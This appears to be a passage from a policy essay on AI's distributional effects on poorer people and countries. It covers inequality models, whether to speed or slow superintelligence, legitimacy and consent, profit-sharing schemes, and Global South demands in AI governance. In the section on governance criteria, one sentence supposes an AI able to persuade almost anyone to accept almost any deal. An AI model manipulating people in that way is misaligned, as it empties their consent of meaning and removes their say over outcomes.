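In the model, all the extra income would go to owners of capital rather than to workers as a group. Wages in cognitive jobs would be 11.5% lower than without AI and nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed, but wages in other jobs would be 34% higher. A paralegal would probably lose and an electrician would gain, at least until robots could do electrical work. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

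This is one of three scenarios, and the researchers don't assign probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, GDP is only 1.6% higher in 2030, so there is much less to share. Korinek and colleagues also point out that, in standard models, investors eventually build enough new machines that the return on capital falls back to normal, and workers then receive the gains in productivity. Those gains may come too late to help someone who loses a job at 58.

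Economists disagree about whether AI will widen inequality among households. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, find that the competing accounts describe different ways AI affects inequality. AI may reduce a highly paid lawyer's earnings, for example, but raise the value of any shares the lawyer owns. Fortune (2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues that higher wages at the top could spill over to low-paid workers. If those gains don't spread, governments may struggle to compensate people who lose out. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could erode revenue from taxes on labour just as more people need support.

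Rich countries will probably gain more than poor ones at first. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries, and that better access and preparation probably wouldn't fully close the gap. Growth in some poorer economies might slow for a while. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, a 2026 IMF working paper, the best-prepared countries adopt AI early, and the cost of capital rises for the others. If investors can earn more from AI in Singapore, for example, a factory owner in Cambodia has to pay more to borrow.

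UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but warns that it could also reverse a decades-long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Poorer countries could still benefit from AI even if they gain less than rich ones. By Jones's formula with γ = 1, someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as an American should accept more risk than the American if their growth is more than about a third of the American's.

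### Two arguments about what is fair

People who want AI sooner and people who want it slowed both appeal to the interests of the poor. One argument holds that delay hurts poor people most because they have the greatest need for growth and medicine. The other holds that speed makes poor people carry a risk they didn't choose, for gains they may never receive. Prioritarianism can't settle the matter, because it doesn't establish what poor people's interests are. The two arguments rest on different factual premises:

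| | Delay harms the poor | Speed is unfair to the poor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits | Reach poor people widely | Mostly bypass them |
| Other ways out of poverty and disease | Too slow | Good enough to make waiting bearable |
| Risk of catastrophe | Small, or waiting barely reduces it | Substantial, and waiting reduces it |
| What a slowdown would stop | Useful tools as well as dangerous models | Mainly the most powerful models |

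Suppose a poor country has 50 million people, and AI-designed treatments could prevent 50,000 deaths there each year. A five-year delay would mean 250,000 deaths that the treatments could have prevented. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 500,000 of the country's people on average, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than half a point. If the treatments reach only a fifth of the people who need them, the delay would mean 50,000 more deaths, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a tenth of a point.

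Poor coverage weakens the case against delay more than slow delivery does. If treatments always take 20 years to reach patients, postponing their invention by five years still postpones their arrival by five years. A long wait weakens that case mainly because other treatments may appear in the meantime.

Past technologies support both sides. Combination drug treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. At the end of 2003, about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, around 2% of those who needed it. Cheap generic drugs and donors' money then extended treatment to millions. Mobile phones spread across Africa with much less help. Fan and Nguyen note that phones and the internet reached a wide range of occupations, whereas AI use has so far been concentrated in better-paid ones.

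The current evidence on who gains from AI fits the argument against speed better than the argument for it. But it mostly concerns software for office work. An effective malaria vaccine would benefit very different people, so data on who uses chatbots can't show who would receive it. The evidence also doesn't show how dangerous AI is or how much a delay would reduce the danger.

A well-designed slowdown could avoid part of the conflict. Mahler and colleagues recommend "Small AI", light programs that run on ordinary phones, such as a tool that identifies a crop disease from a photograph. Governments could spread such tools while holding back the training of more powerful systems. Farmers would lose little, but patients would lose out if new medicines depended on the more powerful systems.

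### What would make the decision legitimate

Even a decision that turned out well could wrong the people who had no say in it. There are three main accounts of what would make such a decision legitimate.

On the consent account, nobody may impose a serious risk on people without their agreement. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence. Taken strictly, though, the account gives each of eight billion people a veto. It would also forbid much of ordinary life, since drivers and airlines impose small risks on strangers.

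One way to relax the requirement is to let people impose a risk if they compensate those who bear it. Full compensation would be very expensive. If a life is valued at $10 million, or about 250 years of average American consumption, compensating an American for a 1% risk of death would take two and a half years of that consumption. If people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of their consumption, compensating humanity for a 1% risk of extinction would cost two and a half years of world consumption. An American would also receive about 50 times as much as someone in one of the poorest countries for the same risk.

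On the second account, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. No single person has a veto, so a majority can accept a risk on behalf of a minority that objects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that, taken seriously, this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That seems absurd for most decisions, but extinction would affect everyone. The principle also applies to a decision to stop, so if a ban on superintelligence delays a cure, people with the disease should have a say too. Their claim is weaker under the consent account, because withholding a benefit is usually less serious than imposing a danger.

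On the third account, a decision is legitimate if people broadly share the results and accept them. Political scientists call this output legitimacy. It explains why people often accept the decisions of unelected central banks. But people can judge the results only afterwards, and nobody would be left to judge them after human extinction. A company that took a reckless risk and succeeded would also pass this test if it shared the gains.

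Applied to two ways in which someone might actually decide to build superintelligence, the accounts give these results:

| | A few companies decide | The US and Chinese governments decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Customers accept terms of service, and other people agree to nothing | Americans can vote, Chinese citizens can't replace their leaders, and people elsewhere have no part |
| A say for all affected | Only owners and managers have one, unless outsiders can overrule them | The two governments represent about a fifth of humanity at most |
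| Shared results | Depends on binding promises to share profits | Depends on sharing gains with other countries |

An agreement between the two governments would therefore represent more of the people at risk than a decision by companies, but it would still exclude about four-fifths of them. An agreement to pause would exclude them too, though a pause would be easier to reverse than extinction.

### Criteria for governing superintelligence

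Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with very different views, without choosing between moral theories. The criteria they derive for efficiency include safety, timely progress, and the ability to stabilise the world if competition would otherwise end in catastrophe. Those for process include technical understanding, wisdom and the capacity to act quickly.

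Companies understand the technology well and act quickly, but none of them can force the others to stop racing. Two governments acting together could do that if they controlled nearly all the necessary computers and had experts they both trusted.

The distribution criteria matter most to poor people. "Universal benefit" requires that everyone exposed to the risk gets some share of the gains. This is a weak condition, because one dollar each would satisfy it. Elsewhere Bostrom and colleagues ask for a "commensurate" portion, which is a much stronger requirement, but they don't say how large that portion should be.

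They also want "epsilon-magnanimity", meaning that whoever controls a vastly richer world spends at least a tiny fraction of its wealth on other people's needs. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. But even at 15% a year, the rate in the extreme scenario for the United States, that growth would take about 30 years. Many people who are old or poor today would not live to receive the money.

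Small shares could help much sooner if they went only to the poorest people. The United States spent about 0.2% of its national income on foreign aid in 2024. The same share of an economy 50 times larger would be about $3 trillion a year, or nearly $4,000 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. But the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, so even a tiny share is not guaranteed.

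Another criterion is continuity, which means that the transition should not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary. Rich people have more reason to want this than poor people do. Bostrom and colleagues note in a footnote that people who start out badly off would gain on average if everyone swapped places at random. They add that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce inequality, not change who is rich.

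The best practical argument from Bostrom and colleagues is for negotiating early. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, each country or company has a selfish reason to agree that the winner will share, much as homeowners buy insurance before they know whose house will burn. Once one country or company looks likely to win, it has less reason to agree. Another reason to negotiate early is that Bostrom and colleagues imagine an AI that could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, and people's agreement would mean little once such a system existed.

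### Ways to share the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, including Dafoe and Flynn, proposed the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits it makes. Suppose the world's annual output is $120 trillion and a company has pledged a fifth of any profits above 1% of that output. If the company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, it owes $240 billion, or $300 for each person in extreme poverty. No company has made even half of the $1.2 trillion profit at which payments would begin, so signing costs little now.

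A clause like this would give the farmer in Tanzania a stake in AI's success, but only if the company kept its promise. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and promised the surplus to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company instead. The clause also wouldn't help a displaced paralegal if many companies shared AI's profits and each stayed below the threshold.

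Public ownership would also pay out at ordinary profit levels. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. If a national fund owned a tenth of all American capital in the extreme scenario, it would receive 5.5% of GDP before depreciation. Workers who lost wages to AI would get some of the money back as owners, so they would have less reason to oppose AI. But a government that depended on AI companies for revenue would lose money by restricting them. Giving the shares to a fund that can't influence regulators would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because voters would still receive the dividends. People in other countries would get nothing unless the fund included them.

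Cash transfers could begin before AI makes anyone very rich. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes a debate between people who favour retraining, because they expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, and people who favour a basic income, because they expect it to displace workers permanently. A guaranteed income reduces the threat to someone who fears losing her job, whichever group is right.

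The effect of cash transfers on attitudes to catastrophic risk would depend on the conditions attached. Payments made only if AI succeeds give people a reason to accept more risk, while payments made regardless of how AI turns out make people richer now, and in Jones's model richer people should accept less risk for the same growth. Safety advocates and AI companies might therefore both support cash transfers but want different conditions.

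Access to computing power appeals more to governments than to households. It would let universities and companies in poorer countries adapt models to local languages and needs, and it would give people who are now indifferent to AI a reason to want it developed. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the capacity to use new knowledge productively. Mahler and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023. Rented computing power would benefit few of the rest unless they also had electricity, teachers and cheaper data.

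Whoever supplies the computers also gains influence. CSIS's *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?* describes the gap between optimism and preparation in emerging economies as a "golden opportunity" for American partnerships and exports. A government whose hospitals relied on American AI models might hesitate to support limits on the companies that made those models.

Countries could instead get access to AI in exchange for accepting safety rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. A similar AI treaty could offer computing power and safe models to countries that accept inspections and agree not to host dangerous training runs. Poorer governments would benefit directly from safety rules, but they also have reason to distrust the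 offer, since the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

### What poorer countries ask for

Poorer countries have had little part in writing international rules on AI. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) describes AI governance as fragmented and dominated by developed countries, with most developing countries having little influence despite their large stake. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI. Seven rich countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

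The UN gives these countries the most equal voice. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance that is open to every member state. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither body can give orders to a company or a government. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, sees the UN as a "supportive facilitator", according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025).

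India hosted the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the first in the series held in a developing country. Earlier summits had begun with the dangers of the most powerful models, while India put more emphasis on development and wide access to AI. Around ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the American delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

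Governments of poorer countries mostly ask for the means to use and build AI. At a meeting in Rwanda in 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion fund to pay for computing, skills and local companies. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Some governments that want this access also want safety rules. *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg that countries should agree on a pact that includes human oversight and safety by design.

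China benefits politically from these demands. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warns that the US could end up following rules others have written. The article notes that Beijing has long called for developing countries to have a larger voice. China also has a material interest, because countries without their own AI industries are potential customers for Chinese models.

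Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the proposed Manchester Compact: humans should be able to direct AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

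Burnham also offers other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help governments that want to test models but have no experts of their own. If the four guardrails worked, they would protect people in poor countries as well as rich ones, but they don't include a share of profits, computing power or a vote on how much risk to accept.

Poorer governments have little power to demand these things now, because countries with almost no advanced computers can't slow AI by refusing to build it. Their cooperation would matter more if dangerous models became cheap enough to run anywhere, because one country outside the compact could then undermine it. Offering them access to computing or a share of the gains would give them a reason to join before that happens. No low-income country is a member of the G20, so Tanzania would have to ask for this through the African Union,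 which joined in 2023.
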